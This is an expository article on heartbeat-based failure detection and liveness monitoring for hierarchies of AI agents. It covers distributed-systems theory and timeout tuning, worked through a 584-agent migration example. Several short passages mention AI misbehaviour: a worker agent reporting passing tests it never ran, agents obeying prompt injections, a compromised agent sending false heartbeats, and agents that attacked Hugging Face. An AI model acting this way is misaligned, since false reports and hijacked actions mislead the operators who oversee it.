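# Failure detection and liveness monitoring in hierarchies of autonomous agents

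## Hierarchies of agents and the failures they do not report

Failure detection is the branch of distributed computing that deals with remotely detecting when a program has stopped working. A crashed program cannot report its own crash, so programs usually send heartbeats, which are small messages sent at regular intervals to show that they are still running. When the heartbeats stop, the receiver suspects a failure. Liveness monitoring is the continuous use of such signals to track which programs are running. By 2026 those programs include AI agents that direct other AI agents, sometimes hundreds or thousands of them. Whoever is at the top of such a hierarchy usually learns about the bottom from the agents in between, so a single failure in the middle can hide everything below it.

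### Agents, managers and the controller

An agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, with tools and some freedom of action. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it more briefly as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model picks a tool, such as a web search or a command that runs code, reads the result, and picks the next one until it judges the task done. Nobody fixes the steps beforehand, so the length of a run is hard to predict, which matters a good deal for failure detection.

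A manager is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their reports. In Anthropic's research system, as it stood in June 2025, a lead agent read the user's question, wrote a plan and started three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searched on its own and returned its findings, and the lead then decided whether it needed more. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents for most uses.

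A subagent can also be a manager, and several levels of managers and subagents form a reporting hierarchy, a tree in which tasks go down and results and status reports come up. A subtree is a manager together with every agent below it. The controller is the component or person at the top, responsible for every agent below. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" in nearly the same sense, for a human, or software acting on a human's behalf, who is responsible for running a set of agents. The protocol is a version 0.1 proposal from October 2026 that no standards body has endorsed, but it is one of the few documents that set out liveness rules specifically for AI agents.

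Designers of agent hierarchies want reports to get shorter as they move up, because a short digest from a subagent leaves its manager's limited working context free for the main task. According to Anthropic, this makes the lead agent an information bottleneck, and critical details often disappear or get summarized away after several handoffs. A summary is likely to omit that one worker out of hundreds has stopped answering.

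### How many agents run at once

The largest figure from a laboratory is Anthropic's. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters in September 2026, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Many unrelated jobs may share that platform, so the figure does not give the size of any one hierarchy. For a single job, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts OpenAI's announcement, also in September, that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. OpenAI's researcher Noam Brown later said he had no evidence that the problem needed so many. He said perhaps 1,000 would have done nearly as well, but the company had not run the experiment because of its cost. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5,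 most of the gain came in going from one agent to ten, and beyond that extra agents mainly made the work faster. A team of several hundred is thus well within what laboratories were running in 2026, though it may often be more than a job requires.

Not all of these systems are trees. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's newer agents create their own structures to suit the task, and the hundreds of agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 had organized themselves into teams unprompted. A fixed hierarchy is a simplification of such systems, since reporting lines can change during the run. Failures can still be hidden wherever one agent's state reaches the controller only through another agent.

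Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in an opinion piece, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume at which companies deploy them. They focus mostly on monitoring what agents do, including the cost of logging every step and the false alarms that overwhelm human reviewers. Anthropic's platform addresses part of this problem with a monitor that, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, screens every action before the agent carries it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. But a crashed agent takes no actions, so this kind of monitor has nothing to screen. Checking whether an agent is running at all is a narrower task that takes much less work, and it needs a separate signal.

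### An example with 584 agents

Consider a company that has to move its software from one framework to another. The software consists of 512 services, each with its own code and tests, and each service goes to one worker agent. Above the workers are two levels of managers:

| Level | Number of agents | Each one directs | Agents in one subtree, manager included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 8 | 8 sub-leads | 73 |
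| Sub-leads | 64 | 8 workers | 9 |
| Workers | 512 | none | – |

A single controller monitors 584 agents: 8 leads, 64 sub-leads and 512 workers. Each lead's subtree contains 73 agents (the lead, its 8 sub-leads and their 64 workers), which is one eighth of the total. Every agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. That makes 58.4 heartbeats a second, or about five million a day, which is a trivial load for a modern server if each message is small.

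### Kinds of failure

Engineers classify failures by what the other side can observe, whatever the cause. In a **crash**, the agent stops and sends nothing more, for example when a worker runs out of memory halfway through its work. In an **omission**, the agent keeps running but one or more of its messages never arrive. For example, a worker finishes and sends its result, but the network drops it, so the sub-lead keeps waiting for work that is already complete. Anthropic gives the example of a router that passes events between agents. If the router drops an event, the system "fails silently, handling nothing but never crashing".

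A **late response** arrives after the time the receiver allowed for it. Late responses are common among AI agents. In Anthropic's example of agents that work independently, one worker may take two minutes and another twenty. A model provider's rate limit can also delay an agent that is working correctly. A sub-lead that gives up after ten minutes will discard good work.

**Arbitrary** failure covers everything else, including wrong answers and false claims. It is also called "Byzantine" failure, after a puzzle about generals who send each other conflicting messages because some of them are traitors. A worker fails in this way if it reports passing tests it never ran, or if it obeys a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely.

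These classes are nested. A crash is an omission of every message after some moment, an omission is a response that is infinitely late, and arbitrary failure includes all of them. A manager waiting for a message therefore can't distinguish a crash, a lost message and a slow agent, because in each case nothing has arrived. The manager can rule out a crash and a lost message only if the message arrives later.

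Any of the four can be a silent failure, one that produces no error message or alert. Inside a single program, when a function fails, the language's error handling usually passes the problem to the function that called it. Separate agents have no such mechanism unless somebody builds it, and an agent that has crashed can't report its own crash. Anthropic listed error propagation across subagents among the difficulties it expected once its lead agents stopped waiting for each batch of subagents to finish.

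### Heartbeats, timeouts and the dead man's switch

A heartbeat makes silence informative because it is expected at regular intervals. If an agent is supposed to send a message every 10 seconds, a one-minute gap needs an explanation. Ordinary telemetry, the logs and measurements that software emits as it runs, sets no such expectation, so a missing record may mean that nothing happened, that the logging system kept only a sample, or that the agent has crashed.

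The receiver also needs a timeout, the time without a heartbeat after which it suspects a failure. In the proposal by Gosmar and colleagues, each agent registers with a status server outside the reporting hierarchy and declares an interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If 2.5 intervals pass without a message, the server marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies whoever is watching. The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some irregular network delay. With a 10-second interval, the timeout is 25 seconds. In their worked example, an agent's last message arrives at 17:01:39 and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. Any message from the agent counts as a heartbeat, but messages that others send about it do not. If they did, a manager's routine mentions of a worker could keep the worker listed as live long after it had crashed.

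Heartbeats are a push design, in which each agent sends messages unprompted. In a pull design, the monitor requests each agent's state and waits for a reply. Container orchestrators, the programs that start and restart software across a cluster of machines, commonly poll in this way. The monitor must still infer a crash from silence, since a crashed agent cannot reply. Pull also requires more messages as observers multiply. If a dashboard, an alerting system, a scheduler and an audit tool each polled all 584 agents every 10 seconds, they would send 2,336 requests per round and need as many replies, whereas push takes 584 messages to one server that all four can read. Polling misses any state that begins and ends between two polls, and it requires agents behind a firewall to accept incoming connections. However, it can work on agents that nobody can modify, provided they already have an endpoint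 to query. Using both designs helps locate faults. If an agent answers a direct probe after its heartbeats have stopped, then probably the agent is still up and the fault is in the reporting path.

The general form of this idea is the dead man's switch. On some trains the driver must keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes apply if the driver collapses and releases it. The software equivalent is a countdown that each heartbeat resets. If the countdown reaches zero, the monitor raises an alarm. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which needs a working component to notice and report a fault, this one goes off unless a working agent keeps resetting the countdown.

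A switch of this kind must distinguish normal endings from abnormal ones. Many subagents terminate once they return the result of their one task, so without a sign-off each completed task would set off an alarm. In ASP, agents send a "deregister" message on clean shutdown so that the server stops monitoring them. MQTT, a messaging protocol that long predates AI agents, has a variant of the switch in which a client gives the message broker a "last will" message on connecting, and the broker publishes it if the connection later breaks without the client signing off.

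Silence still doesn't prove a crash, because a slow network produces the same gap. After 25 seconds the monitor can only mark the agent as suspected, and it may have to reverse that later.

### Two meanings of "liveness"

Engineers who run such systems call an agent live if it is up and able to send signals, so an agent whose heartbeats arrive on time is live. Theorists of distributed computing use "liveness" to mean that something good eventually happens, and "safety" to mean that nothing bad ever happens. In the example, "no two workers ever edit the same file at once" is a safety property, and "every service the controller assigns eventually comes back finished" is a liveness property in the theorists' sense. An observer can tell at a particular moment that a safety property has failed, but can never tell that a liveness property of this kind has failed, because the missing result might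 still arrive later.

Either kind of liveness can hold without the other, and heartbeats are evidence only about the operational kind. A worker that retries the same failing test forever sends every heartbeat on time, but its service never comes back. A worker that crashes is no longer live in the operational sense, but the system still keeps the theorists' property if the worker's sub-lead hands the service to a replacement that finishes it.

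### A lead crashes

In the first case, the 584 agents send no heartbeats. At 14:00 the controller gives each lead its 64 services. At 14:20 the third lead crashes. The controller receives no error, because the lead was the agent that would have sent it. The 72 agents below the lead are now orphans, agents still running after their manager has failed. The workers finish their services and report to their sub-leads, which try to report to the crashed lead. Some sub-leads may record a connection error, but they would normally report it only to that lead.

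By 16:00 the other seven leads have delivered. The controller's records show that the third lead was assigned a task at 14:00 and has returned no result, but they would show the same if the lead were waiting on one difficult service. The protocols agents use to exchange tasks do not distinguish these cases either. Gosmar and colleagues note that the task states in A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents, are visible only to each task's client and do not indicate whether the agent behind the task is alive. The last state the controller received can therefore remain "working" after the lead has stopped. The controller cannot see the tasks further down at all, because their clients were the lead and its sub-leads.

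The controller could set a deadline, but it would have to be long, perhaps several hours, because migration times are hard to predict and a shorter deadline could cut off a lead that is slow but still working. Until the deadline passes, a controller that needs all eight results has to wait. Anthropic described a smaller version of this problem in its 2025 research system, where one subagent that had not finished searching could hold up the whole system.

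With heartbeats, the time it takes to notice a failure does not depend on the length of the task. If the third lead's last heartbeat reached a status server at 14:20:00, the server would mark the lead unreachable at 14:20:25, however many hours of work remained. The controller would then have good reason to suspect that this lead had failed. Its knowledge of the other 72 agents would depend on whether their heartbeats pass through the silent lead.

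## Why silence does not prove failure

When the status server marks the third lead unreachable at 14:20:25, it only suspects a crash. Whether it could ever confirm the crash depends on how long messages and computations can take. Theorists usually begin with the case in which neither has a time limit.

### Crashed or slow

In an asynchronous system, a message can take any finite time to arrive, and a process can take any finite time to complete its next step. (A process is a running program, so an agent counts as one.) Clocks may drift apart without limit, and a crashed process does not restart.

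Suppose an observer follows a rule that eventually declares every crashed agent crashed. In one run, an agent crashes at noon and the observer declares it crashed at 12:10. In another run, the agent is healthy, but nothing it sends after noon arrives until 12:11. The observer has received the same messages in both runs up to 12:10, so it declares the agent crashed in both, and it is wrong in the second. A rule that waits longer fails in the same way when the delay is longer, so the observer can be sure of never declaring a healthy agent crashed only if it never declares any agent crashed.

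A received message is much better evidence of a process's state than silence. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) describes processes that test one another and classify any process that replies as correct. But a reply only shows that the process was running when it replied, and it may have crashed since.

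### The impossibility result of 1985

The same difficulty prevents processes from reliably agreeing with each other. In the consensus problem, each process proposes a value, and all the processes that do not crash must settle on the same proposed value. The eight sub-leads below the crashed lead would face this problem if they had to choose a replacement from among themselves. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol in an asynchronous system can guarantee a decision if even one process may crash without warning. They assumed a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Their processes had no synchronized clocks, so they could not use timeouts, and they had no other way to detect a crash.

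In the proof, a state of the whole system is bivalent if either decision, 0 or 1, can still follow from it. Some starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise there would be two starting states that differ only in one process's value but lead to different decisions. If that process stays silent, the others cannot tell the two states apart, so they must decide the same way in both. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any bivalent state, and for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the system bivalent. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, yet none ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because the other processes cannot wait indefinitely for a slow one that may have crashed.

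The theorem rules out a guarantee that the protocol will finish, but it allows protocols that never produce conflicting decisions and finish in nearly every run. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always decides if a majority of processes is alive at the start and none dies afterwards, so the impossibility comes from crashes during the run. They say that such problems may still be solvable in practice under more realistic timing assumptions, or if the protocol only has to finish with probability 1.

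A single controller that makes every decision itself does not need consensus. The theorem matters once several agents, or several copies of a status server, have to agree.

### What a failure detector is

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) keeps the asynchronous model and adds a failure detector that can be wrong. Each process has a local module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. A module can add a process, remove it and add it again, and two processes' modules may disagree.

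Let Π be the set of n processes, and let time run 0, 1, 2, … on a clock that no process can read. A failure pattern F gives, for each time t, the set F(t) of processes that have crashed by then. Crashed processes never recover, so F(t) ⊆ F(t+1). The set crashed(F) contains every process that crashes at any time, and correct(F) contains the rest and must have at least one member. A process that is still up but will crash later is therefore not "correct". A history H gives, for each process q and time t, the set H(q, t) of processes that q suspects. A failure detector D is a function that maps each failure pattern F to a set D(F) of possible histories. D(F) can contain more than one history because the same crashes can occur with different message delays, which can lead the detector to make different mistakes.

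Chandra and Toueg describe detectors only by their properties, without mentioning heartbeats or timeouts, so that a proof about an algorithm does not depend on the details of a particular network. Completeness properties specify which crashes a detector must catch, and accuracy properties limit its false suspicions. Each formula below must hold for every F and every H in D(F).

| Property | In words | In symbols |
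|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Eventually every correct process permanently suspects every process that crashes | ∃t ∀p ∈ crashed(F) ∀q ∈ correct(F) ∀t′ ≥ t: p ∈ H(q, t′) |
| Weak completeness | Eventually at least one correct process permanently suspects each process that crashes | ∃t ∀p ∈ crashed(F) ∃q ∈ correct(F) ∀t′ ≥ t: p ∈ H(q, t′) |
| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes | ∀t ∀p, q ∈ Π − F(t): p ∉ H(q, t) |
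| Weak accuracy | Nobody ever suspects some particular correct process | ∃p ∈ correct(F) ∀t ∀q ∈ Π − F(t): p ∉ H(q, t) |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects any correct process | ∃t ∀t′ ≥ t ∀p, q ∈ correct(F): p ∉ H(q, t′) |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects some particular correct process | ∃t ∃p ∈ correct(F) ∀t′ ≥ t ∀q ∈ correct(F): p ∉ H(q, t′) |

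A failure detector needs both completeness and accuracy, because either is trivial to satisfy alone. If every process permanently suspects every other, the detector satisfies strong completeness but fails all four accuracy properties and gives no information. A detector that never suspects anyone satisfies all four accuracy properties but fails even weak completeness as soon as one process crashes. The controller without heartbeats was like this second detector at 16:00, when it had no grounds to suspect the lead that had crashed at 14:20.

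Counting mistakes is a poor way to judge a detector. Chandra and Toueg count one mistake each time a module begins to suspect a process that is still up. A status server that permanently suspected all 584 agents from the start would make at most 584 mistakes, but some detectors that make infinitely many are far more useful.

### The eight classes

Two completeness properties and four accuracy properties give eight classes. The symbol ◇ means "eventually".

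| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Quasi-perfect (Q) | Weak (W) | Eventually quasi-perfect (◇Q) | Eventually weak (◇W) |

Each class in the lower row is equivalent to the one above it, because processes can make up the difference by exchanging messages. Each process repeatedly sends its list of suspects to all the others. A process that receives a list adds those names to its own and removes the sender, which was evidently up when it sent the list. If one correct process permanently suspects a crashed agent, all correct processes eventually do, and the exchange preserves the accuracy property. For a single status server that stays up, strong and weak completeness are the same.

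All eight classes cover only crashes. Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov write in *The Failure Detector Abstraction* that failure detectors do not extend easily to arbitrary failures, because what counts as a failure then depends on the content of the application's messages.

### Reaching agreement despite endless mistakes

Chandra and Toueg showed that an eventually strong detector is enough for consensus if a majority of processes is correct. Their algorithm runs in rounds, and the processes take turns as coordinator. With eight sub-leads choosing a new lead, a majority is five, so up to three may crash. Each round has four steps:

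1. Every sub-lead sends the coordinator its preferred candidate, along with the number of the round in which it adopted that preference.
2. The coordinator waits for five such messages, picks a candidate with the highest round number, and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each sub-lead waits until it either receives the proposal or suspects the coordinator. If the proposal arrives, it adopts the candidate and sends an acceptance. If it suspects the coordinator, it sends a refusal.
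4. The coordinator waits for five replies. If all five are acceptances, it announces the decision. Otherwise the next sub-lead takes over as coordinator.

Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* explain that the detector is needed only in step 3, where every process waits for the coordinator, which may be dead. In steps 2 and 4, the coordinator waits for any five of the eight processes, and at least five are always alive. A process that suspects the coordinator has crashed still sends it a refusal, because the suspicion may be wrong and a live coordinator needs the reply to move on.

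False suspicions cannot make two sub-leads decide differently, because agreement does not depend on the failure detector. Any two groups of five among the eight sub-leads share at least two members, so once five have adopted a candidate in the same round, every later coordinator hears from at least two of them. The coordinator picks the candidate with the highest round number it receives, so it must propose the same one again.

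Whether the sub-leads ever finish depends on the failure detector. Strong completeness ensures that no sub-lead waits forever for a crashed coordinator. Eventual weak accuracy ensures that there is eventually a correct sub-lead that no correct sub-lead suspects any more. When its turn as coordinator comes, it receives the acceptances it needs. The detector can keep adding all the other live sub-leads to its list of suspects and removing them forever.

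The majority is necessary even with an eventually perfect detector. Suppose eight sub-leads form two groups of four, and the algorithm must survive four crashes. If one group is dead from the start, the other must still decide, and it may choose one of its own members. Now suppose that all eight are alive, but messages between the groups are slow, and each group suspects the other until both have decided. Each group receives exactly what it would have received if the other were dead, so the subtree ends up with two leads. Even if the detector is perfect from then on, both groups have already decided. Freiling and colleagues conclude that tolerating mistakes in crash detection requires a correct majority. A detector with weak accuracy from the start needs no majority, and the corresponding algorithm survives the crash of all processes but one.

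### Real networks are not asynchronous

An engineer might object that none of this describes a real system. Messages inside a data centre usually arrive within milliseconds, and a model that allows them to take a year seems too pessimistic. If firm limits existed and everyone knew them, silence would indeed prove a crash. Freiling and colleagues derive the necessary timeout, measured in steps of the waiting process:

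ρ = Δ + s·δ + δ·Δ

Here Δ is the longest delivery time, measured in the sender's steps, s is the number of steps a process needs to receive a request and answer it, and δ is the most steps one process can take while another takes one. Measured in the waiting process's steps, the request takes at most Δ to arrive, the other process takes up to s·δ to answer, and the reply takes up to Δ·δ to arrive, because its delivery time is counted in the other process's steps.

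Most networks do not guarantee such limits. Freiling and colleagues cite years of measurements showing that internet round-trip times vary widely, with a long tail of slow responses. They also cite Cristian and Fetzer's measurements of local networks, where stable periods lasted several orders of magnitude longer than unstable ones, so the engineer is right for most of the day.

In 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer defined two precise models of this middle ground in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In one, delays have a limit, but nobody knows it. In the other, everyone knows the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment, the global stabilization time. After that, it needs to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish. They rejected picking a limit and treating every late process as faulty, because if the limit is too short, all the processes may soon count as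 faulty. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however badly the network behaves, and they reach a decision once the limit holds. The protocols need at least 2t + 1 processes to tolerate t crashes, so a majority must again be correct.

Partial synchrony makes agreement possible, but no process knows when the stable period has begun, so silence at any given moment still does not prove a crash. Dwork and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without a limit on the relative speeds of processes, no consensus protocol can tolerate even one crash, even if messages always arrive on time. For AI agents, this limit is probably harder to establish than one on message delay, since a single tool call can take much longer than any message.

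### A timeout that grows with each mistake

In a partially synchronous system, a simple scheme can implement an eventually perfect detector. Each process p keeps a separate timeout for every process q that it monitors. If no heartbeat from q arrives within the timeout, p suspects q. If a heartbeat from q arrives later, p stops suspecting q and lengthens the timeout for q by one unit.

Chandra and Toueg prove that this works as follows. A crashed process stops sending heartbeats, so eventually none are left in transit, and every correct process times out on it and suspects it permanently. That gives strong completeness. For accuracy, suppose process p falsely suspected a correct process q infinitely often. The timeout would grow each time, so it would eventually exceed the true limit on delays, whatever that is. After that, p could not time out on q again, which contradicts the assumption,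 so the number of false suspicions must be finite.

If a monitor starts with a timeout of 25 seconds and adds one second after each false suspicion, it will falsely suspect an agent at most 15 times, provided the gaps between heartbeats always stay below 40 seconds. The scheme fails in a fully asynchronous system, where delays can keep growing faster than the timeout. Even where it works, the monitor takes longer to notice a real crash after a spell of bad conditions, because the timeout never shrinks.

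### Nine minutes of silence

Suppose one of the 512 workers starts a nine-minute test run at 14:30:00, just as its last heartbeat arrives. It sends heartbeats only between tool calls, so the status server marks it as suspected at 14:30:25. In the asynchronous model, the test run is a single step, and the model allows steps to be this slow.

At 14:35 the server has received exactly what it would have received if the worker had crashed. In Chandra and Toueg's definition, a process knows a statement if the statement is true in every run that the process cannot distinguish from the actual one. Some of those runs contain a crashed worker and others a busy one, so the server can suspect a crash but does not know whether one has happened. When the call ends and a new heartbeat arrives at 14:39, the server knows that the worker was up when it sent that heartbeat. Crashed processes do not recover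 in this model, so the server also knows that its suspicion at 14:30:25 was a mistake. That last conclusion would not follow on a platform that restarts crashed agents under their old names. Without firm time limits, an observer can never know that a suspicion is correct, although it can learn that one was mistaken.

The episode shows that the detector lacks strong accuracy and so is not perfect. It does not test completeness, because no agent crashed. Nor does it disprove eventual accuracy, since no finite series of mistakes can disprove a claim about what happens after some unknown time. If such calls keep recurring and the timeout stays at 25 seconds, eventual strong accuracy fails. Eventual weak accuracy may still hold, since it needs only one agent that the server stops suspecting, perhaps a lead that never runs long tests. That is enough for consensus but little help to a controller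 that has to know about all 584 agents, so an eventually perfect detector is the more sensible goal for monitoring.

At one extra second per mistake, the adaptive scheme would need 515 false suspicions to raise this worker's timeout from 25 seconds to nine minutes. Doubling the timeout after each mistake would take only five, and the proof would still hold, because it requires only that the timeout grow without limit. But a real crash would then go unnoticed for over 13 minutes. If tool calls have no maximum length, no growing timeout is certain to become long enough to prevent false suspicions.

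### What a wrong suspicion may cost

Some suspicions will be wrong, so whatever acts on them must tolerate mistakes. Chandra and Toueg require that a detector's mistakes affect only whether and when an algorithm makes progress. If the detector misbehaves forever, their consensus algorithm may never reach a decision, but it will never reach two different ones. The system may therefore lose liveness, in the theorists' sense introduced earlier, but must keep safety. Chandra and Toueg treat a suspicion as a "hint", and a wrongly suspected process remains a full participant in the algorithm. For example, other processes must still deliver its messages.

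In the migration, a wrong suspicion may waste time but must not cause an incorrect result. Suppose the sub-lead reacts at 14:30:25 by giving the silent worker's service to a replacement. At 14:39 the original worker resumes, so two agents are migrating the same service. If both write to the same files, their edits may mix and break the service. If each works on its own copy and the sub-lead accepts exactly one finished version, the mistake only duplicates some work.

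Databases use the same principle when several machines must jointly commit or cancel a transaction. In the protocol that Freiling and colleagues describe, a machine that gives up waiting for the request to vote cancels the transaction, which it could have done anyway by voting no. If the coordinator had not failed, somebody has to repeat the transaction, but the data stay consistent. The principle is harder to follow for agents that act on the outside world, because if two workers both email a customer, choosing one result afterwards does not recall the other email.

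Timeouts can be shorter where false suspicions only cause delays. Chandra and Toueg would set them close to the average delay, whereas Isis, a toolkit that forces suspected processes to crash, needs them closer to the worst-case delay.

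## Choosing how long to wait for a heartbeat

A short timeout detects crashes quickly but raises more false alarms. A 25-second timeout lets the status server detect the crashed lead at 14:20:25, but the server also suspects healthy agents whose heartbeats the network loses or delays. A ten-minute timeout would cause far fewer false alarms, but the lead's 72 orphans would work for ten minutes with nobody to report to. Chandra and Toueg's completeness and accuracy properties do not help with this choice, because a detector that detects every crash an hour late can satisfy all of them.

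### Measures of speed and accuracy

In 2000, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measures that an engineer can put numbers on. They consider one process that monitors another and at every moment either trusts or suspects it. They use three basic measures, in which a mistake is again a suspicion of a process that is still up:

- Detection time (T_D) runs from a crash to the moment when the monitor starts to suspect the crashed process permanently.
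- Mistake recurrence time (T_MR) runs from the start of one mistake to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration (T_M) runs from the start of a mistake to the moment when the monitor trusts the process again.

Accuracy needs two measures because a detector can be right most of the time and still make many mistakes. Suppose one detector is wrong for 4 seconds out of every 16, and another is wrong for 1 second out of every 4. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If the controller starts a replacement agent at every suspicion, the second detector will cause about four times as many unnecessary replacements. Chen and colleagues call the share of time for which the detector is right the query accuracy probability. It equals 1 − E(T_M)/E(T_MR), where E(T_M) is the average length of a mistake and E(T_MR) is the average time from the start of one mistake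 to the start of the next.

### Heartbeat interval and margin

Chen and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the usual timer, which restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the timer restarts early and is more likely to run out before the next one arrives. Detection time also depends on how long the last heartbeat spent in the network. If an agent crashes right after sending a heartbeat that takes 8 seconds to arrive, a 25-second timer runs out 33 seconds after the crash. The longest possible delay is often orders of magnitude above the average, so detection can be very slow in the worst case.

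Their own algorithm measures from the time when the agent sends a heartbeat. It has two parameters, the heartbeat interval η and a margin δ:

1. The agent sends heartbeat number i at time σᵢ = i·η.
2. The monitor computes a "freshness point" for each heartbeat, τᵢ = σᵢ + δ.
3. At τᵢ, the monitor checks whether it has received heartbeat i or any later one. If so, it trusts the agent until the next freshness point.
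4. If not, it suspects the agent, and trusts it again as soon as heartbeat i or a later one arrives.

Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every η = 10 seconds, and the freshness point for each heartbeat is δ = 15 seconds after it is due to be sent. The agent sends a heartbeat at 14:20:00 and crashes immediately afterwards. Its next heartbeat was due at 14:20:10, so the freshness point for that heartbeat is 14:20:25. The agent never sends it, so the monitor suspects the agent at 14:20:25, even if the last heartbeat took 8 seconds to arrive. If the agent had crashed later in the interval between the two heartbeats, less time would have remained until the same freshness point. Detection therefore takes at most η + δ, regardless of message delay or loss.

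Chen and colleagues prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat interval and the same limit on detection time has a higher query accuracy probability. This is because their monitor suspects an agent only when it has received nothing that the agent sent within roughly the last η + δ seconds. The agent may then have crashed just after sending the last heartbeat that arrived, so any detector that meets the same limit on detection time must suspect it too. The proof does not cover the other measures, so another detector might make fewer but longer mistakes. The basic version needs synchronized clocks, though their variant estimates arrival times from recent heartbeats.

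The average time between mistakes follows from the chance p_S that a mistake begins at a given freshness point:

E(T_MR) = η / p_S

p_S = (1 − p_L) · P(D < δ + η) · ∏ [p_L + (1 − p_L) · P(D > δ − jη)], with j running from 0 to ⌈δ/η⌉ − 1

Here p_L is the share of heartbeats that the network loses, and D is the delay of those that arrive. The factors before the product are the chance that the previous heartbeat arrived in time; if it hadn't, the monitor would already suspect a failure. The product is the chance that every later heartbeat that could have prevented the suspicion is lost or late.

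### False alarms among 584 agents

The Agent Status Protocol, the October 2026 draft that supplied the 25-second timeout, uses the simpler timer. Gosmar and colleagues set the timeout to 2.5 heartbeat intervals and let a server change that multiplier, but not to less than 2. If the timeout were shorter than two intervals, a single lost heartbeat would always cause a false suspicion, because the next one is not due until two intervals after the last arrival. At 2.5 intervals, the heartbeat after a lost one can be up to 5 seconds late without causing a false suspicion. When delays are only milliseconds, this timer behaves almost exactly like Chen and colleagues' algorithm with η = 10 and δ = 15 seconds.

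Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats independently. One loss leaves a gap of 20 seconds and has no effect. Two losses in a row leave a gap of 30 seconds, so the server suspects the agent after 25 seconds and withdraws the suspicion about 5 seconds later. The formula gives p_S = 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000099, so the average time between false suspicions is 10 / 0.000099, or about 101,000 seconds (28 hours). This seems acceptable for a single agent, because the server is right about it 99.995% of the time.

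With 584 agents, however, there is a false suspicion somewhere about every three minutes, or about 500 a day. If the server waits for three consecutive losses, the number falls to about 5 a day. The simplest way to do this is to wait 35 seconds, but the agents can also send heartbeats more often:

| Heartbeat interval | Timeout | Consecutive losses needed | Heartbeats a day | False suspicions a day |
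|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25 s | 2 | 5.0 million | 500 |
| 10 s | 35 s | 3 | 5.0 million | 5 |
| 7 s | 24.5 s | 3 | 7.2 million | 7 |
| 5 s | 22.5 s | 4 | 10.1 million | 0.1 |

Sending a heartbeat every 7 seconds keeps detection time under 25 seconds and removes almost all the false alarms, but it requires 43% more messages. This is usually worthwhile because heartbeats are so small.

Chen and colleagues also derive the parameters from requirements. In their example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages, and the others take 0.02 seconds on average. This gives η = 9.97 seconds and δ = 20.03 seconds. The round values an engineer would probably have chosen, 10 and 20, allow only two heartbeats to arrive before each freshness point, and the average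 time between mistakes would be 28 hours. With η at 9.97 seconds, a third heartbeat is sent 0.09 seconds before the freshness point, which is nearly always enough time for it to arrive. Even one mistake a month per agent would mean about 20 a day among 584 agents, so requirements for a large hierarchy have to start from the total number of mistakes across all agents.

### When losses come in bursts

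All these figures assume that losing one heartbeat does not make losing the next more likely. Chen and colleagues state in a footnote that this holds only if consecutive heartbeats are far enough apart, and that how far depends on the system. The lower rows of the table rely on this assumption most because their heartbeats are closer together.

Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. A burst of losses averages two heartbeats, and a new burst starts at one heartbeat in 200. Half the bursts include a second loss, which gives about 12,600 false suspicions a day with the 25-second timeout. A quarter include a third loss, so the 35-second timeout still gives about 6,300. Waiting for one more heartbeat now only halves the number of false suspicions, whereas it divided the number by 100 when losses were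 independent.

Real losses can be even more concentrated. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent a heartbeat from Switzerland to Japan about every 100 milliseconds for a week. The network lost about 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats. These 23,000 losses came in only 814 bursts, whereas nearly all of them would have occurred singly if they had been independent. The longest burst lasted about two minutes and contained 1,093 consecutive heartbeats.

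An agent that sent a heartbeat every 10 seconds over the same link would have lost at least five in a row during each of the five longest bursts, which all lasted more than 50 seconds. Even under the three-loss rule, it would have been falsely suspected at least five times that week. If losses were independent at a rate of 0.4%, the same rule would produce about one false suspicion in five years. This was one intercontinental link in 2004, and connections inside a data centre are usually much better, but an operator cannot tell from the overall loss rate how losses are distributed.

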